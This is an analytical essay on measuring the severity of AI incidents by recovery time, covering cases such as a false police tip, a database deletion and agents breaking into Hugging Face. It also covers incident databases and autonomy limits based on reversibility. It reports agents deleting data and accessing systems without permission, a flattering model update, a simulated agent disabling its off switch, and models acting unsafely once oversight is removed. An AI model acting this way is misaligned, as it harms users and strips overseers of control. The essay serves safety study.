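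In the Philadelphia case, the long delay came before anyone noticed the error. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in a form there, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

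Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which draws on other news reports. It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip. No one at Anthropic knew about the tip for at least 62 of those days. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which could prevent similar errors but came too late to affect this one.

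Those 81 days are probably not a recovery time. Mitchell reports that the tip apparently did not divert police resources, and it had been marked as spam. If no detective acted on it, the tip did not disrupt the investigation, so there was no recovery to time. The police objected that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and the victim's relatives may well have been distressed by the news. But that harm would have begun when they heard about the tip, not in July.

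If the tip had named a neighbour and the police had taken it seriously, the neighbour might have faced questions for 81 days and suspicion for much longer. The dates of the tip and the notification would be the same, so those dates alone cannot show whether the incident was trivial or serious.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Recovery from a break-in like this is hard to time because the service may keep running throughout. OpenAI could prevent further damage by stopping its agents, but Hugging Face would still have to close the way in and make sure that the agents had left nothing behind.

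How long the platform's users take to recover depends on what the agents reached. If the agents copied access keys, each user has to replace the exposed key, which takes minutes for someone who reads the warning but may take months for someone who doesn't. If they altered a shared model, everyone who downloaded it needs a clean copy and may have to check the work they did with it. If they copied private data, no repair can undo the disclosure. Recovery time has to be measured separately for each of these harms, and the month of the break-in is not enough to date the start or end of any of them.

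### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. The model scored each application, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and the parents who used them, so the model did not select all the victims. Parents who could not document a small part of their costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros.

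Warnings came long before any remedy. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a few hundred parents, a year before the press coverage that Hoffmann and Frase describe. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments for years and changed its position only in October 2019. That is the earliest reasonable date for containment, though existing debts continued to do damage. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020 under the title "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

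The government promised each wronged parent €30,000. That may have been enough to return a parent who had a small debt and had kept home and job to their baseline or better. For a parent who had lost a house, it was only a first instalment, and compensation for larger losses required an individual assessment. By 2025 the authorities had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for a final settlement.

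Recovery times therefore vary widely within this one scandal. Someone wrongly accused in 2018 who recovered after the 2021 payment took about three years, while someone accused in 2013 and still in difficulty in 2025 had gone 12 years without recovering. Some of the harm is permanent. The authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care. Researchers dispute how many of these placements the debts caused, but no settlement can return the years those families spent apart.

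### The two rankings

Nobody has put a comparable damage figure on all six cases, so the ranking by immediate damage below is a judgement. It is based on the losses and the number of people exposed that were known when each incident first received wide publicity. The ranking by recovery time uses the longest period that the evidence supports. It leaves out Hugging Face because its place would depend on what the agents copied or changed.

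| Incident | Rank by immediate damage | Rank by recovery time | Recovery time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 1 | 1 | At least 12 years for some parents |
| GPT-4o update | 2 | 3 | About 5 days, for the model only |
| PocketOS database | 3 | 4 | 2–3 days, for the data only |
| Swedish television season | 4 | 2 | At least 79 days |
| False police tip | 5 | 5 | No known harm to recover from |
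| Hugging Face break-in | Unranked | Unranked | ? |

The television season changes rank the most when incidents are graded by time to recovery. Its loss affected one production, injured no one and left no customers stranded at a counter, yet it takes far longer to repair than the failures at PocketOS and OpenAI. OpenAI still had the previous model and Railway still had a copy of the database, but TV4 had only the raw footage, so people have to redo the editing at human speed.

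The same explanation fits the Dutch case. A tax office can correct a debt in its records within minutes, but it can't restore a family's credit, housing or health from a backup. Immediate damage depends heavily on how many people rely on the thing that fails, while recovery time depends on whether something can replace it. Severe immediate damage and slow recovery can occur together, as they did in the Netherlands, but either can occur without the other.

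Some of these rankings could change. GPT-4o is second on immediate damage because so many people used it. If only documented losses counted, it would fall to fourth, below the two deletions. PocketOS would rank above GPT-4o on recovery time if the billing problems really lasted for weeks, and GPT-4o might rank above everything but the Dutch scandal if anyone tracked how long its users took to recover. The television season incident is still unresolved, so its recovery time can only grow.

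The false tip would rise from last place to roughly level with the television season if a grader counted the 81 days from the tip to the notification. Few people would accept a ranking that put a web form the police apparently ignored above an update to a model with 500 million users.

Measuring only the time to restore service would produce an even worse result. The Dutch benefits system kept taking applications and paying most families throughout the scandal, so its recovery time would be zero. The gravest of the six incidents would then tie with the false tip as the least severe.

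As in the invented benefits case, a scale of magnitude would have shown how serious the Dutch scandal was only late. If the ombudsman's report in 2017 had covered 300 parents who each lost $20,000, the direct loss would have been $6 million, or level 3 on the five-level scale. Paying €30,000 to each of 40,000 parents costs €1.2 billion, which is well inside level 4. The level rose partly because investigators found more victims. But a grader who had asked in 2017 how long the known victims would need to recover might have recognized the severity from the first 300.

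### Where the time went

Imagining that a person had made the same mistake is one way to separate the AI system's share of a delay from everyone else's. At PocketOS, recovery would have taken almost exactly as long. The agent's part lasted nine seconds, about 0.004 percent of the two and a half days of recovery. The rest came from the way Railway handled deletions and backups.

A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the API. If the API had offered that window in April, the founder could have reversed the deletion soon after he noticed it. The rental companies might then have lost an hour instead of a Saturday, even though the agent would have behaved just as badly.

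If TV4 is right, a person made the mistake in the television season case, so there is no need to imagine one making it. All of the delay comes from the failed backup and the work of editing.

The AI system had a larger share in the GPT-4o case, both because it gave the bad advice and because its fault, flattery, is hard to detect by asking people whether they like it. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to approve, and its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch, and its staff decided to overrule the testers. About three of the five days passed before OpenAI recognised the problem, and the repair took the other two.

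At least three-quarters of the 81 days in the Philadelphia case passed before Anthropic discovered the tip. A person who had sent the police a false tip would normally remember doing it, but an AI model that works through random web pages has no such memory to consult afterwards, and its operator has to find one bad form submission among many harmless actions. That makes slow detection more likely, though better monitoring could have shortened the delay. Anthropic fully controlled the remaining time, at most 19 days between discovering the tip and calling the police.

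In the Netherlands, the law and the institutions caused most of the delay. Without the risk model, officials would have picked other parents to investigate, and the same repayment rule would have ruined many of them. The courts took years to reject the rule. The state then had to reopen tens of thousands of files and assess losses one family at a time, which required trained staff it did not have. The model still affected who suffered, and it used nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International also found that officials could not see why the model had given an application a high score, which must have made wrongful suspicions harder to correct.

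Recovery time thus depends partly on where an AI system fails. This is fair for grading harm, since a victim without a good backup suffers more. But using the same grades to compare AI agents would be misleading, because an agent that happened to work on systems with good backups would look safer.

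## Estimating recovery time from incomplete incident records

A grader needs many cases to estimate how long AI harms usually last. Public databases of AI incidents are the obvious source, but none of the main ones has a field for the date when the affected people recovered.

### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of AI harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell the database's editors to give each incident a single date. This is the date of the harmful event if the sources establish it, and otherwise the date when harm first occurred. If editors can't find either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or of the first news report. There is no field for an end date, though editors can add an optional note about a later correction or court ruling.

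The fallback dates can make a recovery look too short. Suppose a hiring model started rejecting qualified applicants in 2022, but editors can find only the date of a 2025 lawsuit. If the applicants recover in 2026, their recovery will appear to have taken one year instead of four.

CSET's first taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database still displays, came closer because it has both a beginning date and an ending date. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of three incident collections, lists both dates for this database and only a year for the other two. But CSET's annotators used this taxonomy for only about a hundred incidents, and their definition of the ending date is just the date "the incident ended". In the invented benefits case, that could be the day the agency withdrew its model, almost four years before the last household recovered. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*,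 which summarise the later taxonomy, cover matters such as sector, autonomy and testing conditions, but not end dates or remedies.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its incidents from the same database. It lists a risk classification, severity scores in ten categories of harm, the organisations involved and a rating of information quality. Recovery appears only in the wording of the severity scale, in terms such as "reversible" or "long-term".

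The OECD's monitor works from news coverage, most of which appears in the first few days after an event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adds articles to an incident for only four days after the event, and language models generate the severity rating and other details when the incident first enters the monitor. Later articles are likely to become separate events. If a newspaper reported three years later that a family had cleared its debts, the original entry would not change.

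The OECD also has a common format for incident reports, which national authorities can adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out its 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates. The date of first known occurrence isn't among the seven mandatory criteria, so a report can be complete without any date. The person reporting can list compensation as a measure of the harm and remediation as an action taken, without saying when either happened.

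The closest match to recovery time is in CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025). It includes "remediability", the ability to restore people to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one, and "duration", how long they experienced the harm. Duration is closer to recovery time than the proposal's start and end dates, which mark the first and last known occurrences. Dixon and Frase examined twelve databases and frameworks and found that none contained all the components they recommend. They leave the design of a severity rating to later work.

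| Record | Start | End | Remedy | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | One incident date | None | Linked responses, optional notes | None |
| CSET's first taxonomy | Beginning date | Ending date of the incident | None | Only in the definition of "negligible" |
| MIT tracker | From the AI Incident Database | None | None | Only in the severity scale |
| OECD monitor | Date of occurrence | None | None | None |
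| OECD common framework | Optional date | None | Compensation, remediation | None |
| Dixon and Frase's proposal | First known occurrence | Last known occurrence, and duration of harm | Incident response | Remediability |

### What researchers could compute today

The AI Incident Database already shows one interval, the reporting lag, which is the time from the incident date to the publication of the first report. This lag doesn't measure recovery time, because victims may recover before the first report or years after it.

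Researchers could also measure the time to the first response. Atherton and McGregor list six types of response, two of which relate to recovery. "Correction" includes restoring an account, and "redress" includes refunds and reinstatement. But redress also includes compensation and apologies, which may leave a victim well below the baseline. The measure would also cover few incidents, since *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents in the database and found only 48, or 5 percent, with reports tagged as responses. The organisations behind those 48 are probably not typical, since most others had no recorded response.

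A more ambitious option is to search the incident reports for signs of recovery. Mylius built the tool behind the MIT tracker partly so that researchers could reclassify incidents under new taxonomies. They could have a language model look for evidence that the victims had recovered, and require it to give a date and the passage that supports it. The answer would probably be "unknown" for most of the tracker's 1,600 incidents, but the search would show which kinds of harm have enough follow-up reporting to study and which would require contacting the victims.

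### Incidents that are still open

An open incident is one whose recovery had not finished when the data were collected. Leaving out open incidents biases the average recovery time downwards, because slow recoveries are more likely to still be open. The problem is worst for recent incidents. By early December 2026, for example, an incident that began in January could have a recovery time of at most about 11 months. A chart of the average recovery time for closed incidents, grouped by the year they began, would therefore tend to show recovery getting faster even if nothing had improved.

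Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They often use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers followed them. For recovery times, the formula is:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ) over all recovery times tᵢ up to t

S(t) is the estimated share of incidents that have not recovered by time t. At each recovery time tᵢ, dᵢ incidents recover out of the nᵢ that were still unrecovered and under observation just before.

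Suppose a database has five incidents. Three recovered after 2, 5 and 9 days. The other two were still open when researchers last checked them, at 7 and 30 days.

| Day | Event | Under observation just before | Share unrecovered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One recovers | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | One recovers | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 7 | Last check on an open incident | 3 | 60% |
| 9 | One recovers | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
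| 30 | Last check on an open incident | 1 | 30% |

The three closed incidents took an average of 5.3 days to recover. The estimated median for all five is 9 days, the first point at which the unrecovered share falls to half or less. Counting the two open incidents as recovered on the day of their last check gives an average of 10.6 days, which is still too low because both lasted beyond that check.

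The method can give the average time spent unrecovered within a fixed period, which is the area under the curve. For the first 30 days, this average is 13.1 days. It can't give an ordinary average here because nobody knows how long the remaining 30 percent will take to recover.

Five incidents are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 percent interval around the 30 percent figure runs from zero to about 77 percent, so the true median could easily be longer than 9 days.

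The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that an incident has the same prospects of recovery after reports on it stop as other incidents that have lasted as long. This is often doubtful for AI harms. The curve will be too optimistic if a company stops publishing updates on day 7 because the repair is going badly, and too pessimistic if journalists lose interest because the problem is almost fixed. Researchers also need to know when somebody last confirmed that the incident was open, and the databases have no field for that either.

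The grader should keep permanent harms in the unrecovered group throughout. If the incident last checked on day 7 was a death, the standard calculation would treat the victim as someone who might still recover. Keeping the death in the unrecovered group would raise the share unrecovered after day 9 from 30 percent to 40 percent.

Statistical methods cannot add incidents that were never entered in a database. Atherton and McGregor warn that spectacular events, prominent companies and English-language reports are likely to be overrepresented, while harms that occur as "ordinary administration" may be underrepresented. Wrongful benefit decisions are one example of the latter, and can take years to repair. Even a carefully constructed survival curve might therefore understate how long AI harms last.

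### What the records of software outages show

Software companies have timed far more recoveries than AI researchers have. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report for Google, Davidovič ran simulations based on 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents from three companies to test whether mean time to recovery (MTTR) can reveal an improvement. Davidovič concluded that MTTR and similar averages are poorly suited to making decisions or spotting trends.

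Outage durations are heavily skewed, with many short incidents and a few very long ones, which makes improvements in the average hard to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of a team's recovery times is twice the mean. The team makes every repair 10 percent faster and compares 100 incidents from before the change with 100 from after it. By a rough calculation, the average recovery time would still be longer after the change about a third of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test, the team would need more than 5,000 incidents in each group.

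The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports on software failures. Courtney Nash, who started it, argued in her InfoQ talk that MTTR doesn't mean what people think it means. VOID's own reports found skewed durations across companies and little link between an incident's length and the severity rating the company gave it. In slides for USENIX, a computing association, Nash adds that two incidents of the same length can differ greatly in how much surprise and uncertainty they involve.

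The result about averages is only a limited objection to grading harm by recovery time, because each incident's tier depends on its own recovery time, not on those of other incidents. But it is a strong reason not to rank AI developers by their average recovery time or judge a new law by whether the average falls. AI harms range from two-day database failures to benefit scandals that last more than a decade, so their average recovery times would probably be even less stable than those for outages.

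The weak link between duration and severity ratings is a more direct challenge, because if engineers who know their own systems don't rate long incidents as worse, recovery time may be a poor guide to severity. But this depends on what the ratings measure. Companies often rate an outage early on, by how many customers it affects and how badly, which is close to immediate damage. A weak link would then show only that duration differs from immediate damage, which would still be a reason not to use recovery time alone.

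Service outages are also a narrow kind of harm. When a video site comes back after an hour, nearly all its users return to their baseline at the same time, and few suffer lasting effects. A wrongful fraud marker keeps harming people after the agency has repaired its software. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out routine outages unless they have serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care, so most incidents in VOID would not qualify for the AI Incident Database.

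This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover AI failures that are outages, such as an agent deleting a company's database. For other harms, it shows only that the software evidence may not apply. Nobody can yet test whether longer-lasting AI harms tend to be more severe, because the databases lack the dates needed to measure duration.

### Forecasting recovery before release

A developer that wants to set safeguards before releasing a system has to forecast recovery times, and the simplest way is to use comparable past cases. For an agent that edits customer databases, the developer could collect earlier deletions, including those that people caused, and plot a survival curve showing the share still unrepaired over time. The cases should resemble the planned deployment in the quality of the backups, the size of the database and who depends on it, since these affect recovery more than the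 model that made the mistake. If 20 percent of similar deletions remained unrepaired after a week, that figure is a better starting point than the supplier's promise of a quick restore.

Where no comparable cases exist, experts can estimate. The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues spread points over levels of severity, and a panel could do the same for bands of recovery time:

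| Recovery time | Points from one expert |
|---|---|
| Under a week | 40 |
| A week to a year | 30 |
| One to ten years | 15 |
| More than ten years | 5 |
| Never | 10 |

This expert's median estimate of recovery time falls between a week and a year, but the answers also imply a 30 percent chance that recovery takes longer than a year or never happens, which a single best guess would not have shown.

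Saeri and colleagues caution that their results "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the descriptions of the levels could move a risk across their 10 percent reference line. A panel estimating recovery time would have the same problem if its experts had to guess what "recovered" meant. Saeri and colleagues also asked for separate estimates with and without practical measures to reduce the risk. A recovery panel could likewise estimate recovery time with and without the developer's help.

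A third method is a recovery drill, in which an organisation creates a harmless version of the failure and times the repair. Before launching its fraud-detection model, the benefits agency could insert 200 fictitious wrongful flags into a test copy of its system. If the agency didn't warn its caseworkers, the drill would measure how long they took to find the errors as well as to correct them. If they found the errors after 12 days and corrected the last one 16 days later, the agency's own part of a real recovery would probably take at least 28 days, long enough for some families to miss a rent payment.

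Drills work best for databases, payments and other systems an organisation can repair itself. They can't show how long a family needs to find another home. A small drill also understates the recovery time for a large failure if the team can't grow with the backlog. A developer should therefore usually treat the recovery time from a drill as a minimum.

All three methods would improve if developers published their forecasts and checked them later. If they gave each of 100 incidents a 30 percent chance of lasting more than a year, about 30 should last that long. If 60 did, the forecasts would have been far too optimistic.

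### Raters who disagree

Severity ratings vary a lot between raters. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents in ten categories of harm. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.31, or "fair" on the usual scale. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and the weighting penalises large differences more than small ones. The initiative suggests that incomplete reports, differences in experience and the need for judgement all contributed. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the AI Incident Database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because information was missing.

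Several language models did at least as well as this human baseline of 0.31 when the initiative compared their ratings with those the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. This is useful for saving labour, but the baseline is low. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same answer on repeated runs 94 percent of the time across all five classifications in the pilot, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

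Raters might agree more on dates than on words such as "substantial", but only if they are timing the same thing. In the benefits case, one rater might date recovery to the eighth month, when the agency pays the arrears, and another to the end of the fourth year, when the last household recovers. With a cut-off of one year, they would put the harm in different tiers even though they agreed on every fact. Written rules on the baseline and on which victims count would remove much of this disagreement. A database's maintainers could test the rules with little effort by having two people date the same 50 incidents separately before applying the rules to the rest.

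### Closing an incident too early

If a longer recovery time means a higher tier, a company has a reason to call an incident resolved as soon as it can. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, describes a similar problem with targets for how quickly engineers acknowledge an alert. Engineers can meet these targets by clicking a button without fixing anything. This is a vendor's observation about a different measure, and nobody has studied how often companies close AI incidents early. However, in the OECD's framework, the submitters who can describe the action taken are those from the organisation that developed or deployed the system.

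Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends fixing the start and stop times in advance, counting a reopened incident only once, and publishing the median and the 90th percentile beside the mean. Counting a reopened incident twice can make recovery look much faster than it was. Suppose a company declares a failure resolved on day 5, reopens it on day 12 and finally repairs it on day 20. Treating this as two incidents gives recovery times of five and eight days, an average of 6.5, whereas treating it as one gives 20 days.

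These rules stop some tricks but still leave the company to decide when its victims have recovered. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Such an agency could also check end dates. It could find out which companies habitually close incidents too soon by contacting a random sample of victims six months after closure, without following every case.

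Victims shouldn't have sole control of the end date either. Someone whose compensation depends on still being harmed has a reason to delay that date, and someone who is ashamed or exhausted may stop replying long before they recover. Where possible, the end date should be based on evidence that both sides can check, such as a cleared debt or a deleted fraud marker.

### The fields a database would need

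A database could collect what it needs with the following fields. Each affected group and type of harm would have its own entry.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Affected party and harm | For example, "200 households, lost income" |
| Baseline | The state before the harm, or the state expected without it |
| Onset | The date the harm began, and whether it is exact or estimated |
| Detection, containment and service restored | A separate date for each |
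| Recovery status | Recovered, open, permanent or unknown |
| Recovery dates | When half, 90 percent and all of the victims had recovered |
| Last check | The latest date on which somebody confirmed the status |
| Remedy | What was restored, what was only compensated, and when |
| Evidence for the end date | The company, the victims, a court or an investigator |
| Reopened | The date and reason, with the original onset unchanged |

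"Unknown" has to be a separate status from "open". Otherwise, an incident nobody has followed up would look like one that investigators have confirmed is still doing damage.

Few editors could fill in all of this. Dixon and Frase argue that simple, practical taxonomies are more likely to encourage people to report incidents, and the OECD limited its mandatory criteria for a similar reason. A database that already records the incident date could start by adding only the recovery status, the date of full recovery and the date of the last check. Researchers could draw a survival curve from those four fields. Editors could begin with the harms most likely to last, such as lost benefits, false accusations and serious injuries.

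## Setting an AI agent's autonomy by what can be undone

A company that connects an AI agent to its email or databases has to decide in advance what the agent may do without a person's approval. Rules of this kind are called autonomy limits. Researchers, companies and the government of Singapore have begun to base these limits on whether anyone can undo an action, but hardly any of their rules take into account how long undoing it would take.

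### Counting the steps back

A mathematical version of the idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a reward. An agent that earns its reward for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty for side effects:

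total reward = task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour takes little extra effort, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The measure of distance depends on the number of steps back. The reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to get there by the fastest route and γ (gamma) is a number just below 1. With γ at 0.99, one of the values in the experiments, the scores are:

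| Steps needed | Reachability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 |
| Unreachable | 0 |

This converts recovery time into a score between 0 and 1, with permanent harm at 0. But the choice of γ determines how slow a recovery can be before it counts as permanent. At γ = 0.99, reachability halves every 69 steps. If each step is a day, a repair that takes 16 months scores almost the same as no repair.

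Using N also assumes that the agent starts the recovery at once and takes the best route. A wrong payment that one keystroke could reverse scores 0.99 even if nobody notices it for a year. Reachability therefore measures the fastest possible recovery, and the actual recovery may take much longer.

The simplest penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one of 100 vases gets no further penalty for breaking the rest. Grading harm by recovery time alone has the same flaw, because one death and a million deaths are both permanent and would get the same grade. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much less reachable each possible state is from the current state than from the baseline, and average these reductions. They call this relative reachability. Each additional broken vase makes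 more states unreachable, so the penalty rises.

However, the penalty can rise very little as damage increases. Suppose that the only thing that can change in a room is which of its 100 vases are broken, and ignore discounting. Breaking one vase rules out half of the possible arrangements, breaking two rules out three-quarters, and breaking ten rules out 99.9 percent. The penalty for breaking all 100 is therefore only about twice that for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most, which could correct this.

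### The sushi and the vase

The choice of baseline caused at least as much trouble as the choice of formula. In one test, the agent walked through a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because that state could not be restored once the customer had eaten the sushi.

The alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline failed when the agent's task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it counted as a side effect. In the versions that penalise even reversible changes, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

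Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, then follow both worlds forward to catch delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this avoided both kinds of bad behaviour, though only in tiny simulated worlds where a computer can list every state. The method can still miss harm an agent causes. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

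A penalty for lost options can also fail to keep an agent under control. In another test that used the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled its own off switch and finished its task under some versions of the penalty. Those versions penalised only reductions in what the agent could reach, and disabling the switch caused none.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) takes a related approach, rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might be given later. The method uses a baseline policy, which describes what happens by default, to filter out changes the agent did not cause. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, but it leaves the choice of baseline policy to later work.

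### Five classes of action

No company can list every possible state of its computer systems, so more recent work labels actions instead. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published Reversibility Classes, which sort the actions of AI agents into five groups:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested autonomy limit |
|---|---|---|
| R0 No effect | Nothing | Act alone |
| R1 Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
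| R2 Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3 Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 Irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever the agent acts for must be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email to a customer fails the last condition, because deleting the message does not make the customer forget it.

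When an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An unclassified tool normally goes into R4. Canada, by contrast, tells departments completing its questionnaire for automated decisions to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they are unsure.

The classes have no time limits, so restoring a file in a second and restoring a database over three days can both be R1. The classes also don't measure severity, and Waghmare and Sufi don't offer them as a substitute for it. If an agent silences a hospital oxygen alarm for two minutes, anyone can turn the alarm back on with a click, but a patient may die in the meantime.

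Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The registry lists 333 tools as R0, mostly because they only read information, and 115 as R4. The other 88 are in the three classes between. By this count, more than half of the tools that change anything have irreversible effects.

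These labels are drafts, and a review suggests that many are too low. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools and were higher for 67. The disagreement was greatest in R1, the class that matters most for autonomy because an agent may change things in it without asking. He moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 up and left one in place.

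Neither set of ratings is a reliable standard, because Sufi was the only reviewer, co-authored the study, and relied on AI suggestions that sometimes contained errors. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could carry out the repair. People who disagree about those facts will give the same tool different classes, and an organisation that relies on the lower class will let its agent skip an approval.

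### When undoing destroys later work

Reversing an action can do damage even when everyone agrees that the action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, simulated a later edit by somebody else, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring the earlier copy erased the later edit in all eight trials. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit protected the later edit but left the mistake in place. Merging removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

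A test with SQLite, a widely used database program, shows how easily a check can miss this kind of loss. The tool created a table, and somebody then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the new row. Anyone comparing the database before and after would have recorded a perfect recovery.

In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the documented way to undo the agent's change is to step back by one version. If a colleague had saved a version after the agent did, that step removed the colleague's version from the current history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

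These were small tests on invented data, designed to look for such problems, so they do not show how often the problems occur. But they illustrate why a label such as R1 depends on time. Undoing a mistake within the first minute usually loses no later work, but after a week there may be hundreds of later edits, and a person would have to sort the good changes from the bad. The same action can therefore move from R1 to R3 even if the agent has not changed.

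The class can also depend on the software around the agent. When the experimenters closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the draft was in a more elaborate text editor, it was lost in all three. The browsers' set-ups differed in other ways, so this is not a fair comparison of browsers, but it is a good reason to test a recovery before relying on it.

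### How often agents do what nobody can reverse

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls (individual actions that agents take through software) from customers of its public API. About 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and about 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

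A Claude model classified these calls from their context, and Anthropic found that it often labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for agents that handle sales or payments.

The figure is also a rate per action, not per task. If each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one irreversible call. Calls are not independent, though, since an agent that sends emails may send dozens and one that edits code may send none. Anthropic could not link the calls into whole tasks, so nobody can calculate from its data what share of tasks include an irreversible call.

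If AI models reliably slowed down before irreversible actions, outside limits would matter less. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how 20 models respond when a situation becomes riskier. They took recorded tasks, stopped each one just before a risky decision and changed one of six properties, including reversibility. For example, they could replace a tool that moves files to a recoverable bin with one that deletes them permanently. Their definition of irreversibility covers practical as well as technical consequences, so leaking a secret in a post counts as irreversible even if someone deletes the post.

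The test has 1,249 items. The five leading models acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent of cases when there was no safe way to do what the user asked, compared with 5 to 7 percent when there was one. Language models judged the results, and their safety verdicts matched those of human raters in 79 percent of a sample.

Models acted unsafely most often when the experimenters removed oversight (60 percent) or raised the number of people or files affected (57 percent). They did so less often when the action was made harder to undo. In 86 cases, a model that had acted safely in the original task then faced a version with no check before the action took effect. It acted unsafely in 45 of them.

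In one of these tasks, a user asked the agent to share a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers with a marketing agency, a disclosure that could not be undone. Eight of nine models did not send it. When the user approved the sharing in advance and said they would be unavailable, all nine sent the file. Newer versions have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models tested, but the result is a reason not to rely on a model's own caution when nobody is available to answer its questions.

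### Singapore's framework and a company that used it

Singapore published guidance for companies on AI agents in January 2026. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent's error could do. An agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but if it signs a contract, correcting a database won't cancel the resulting obligations.

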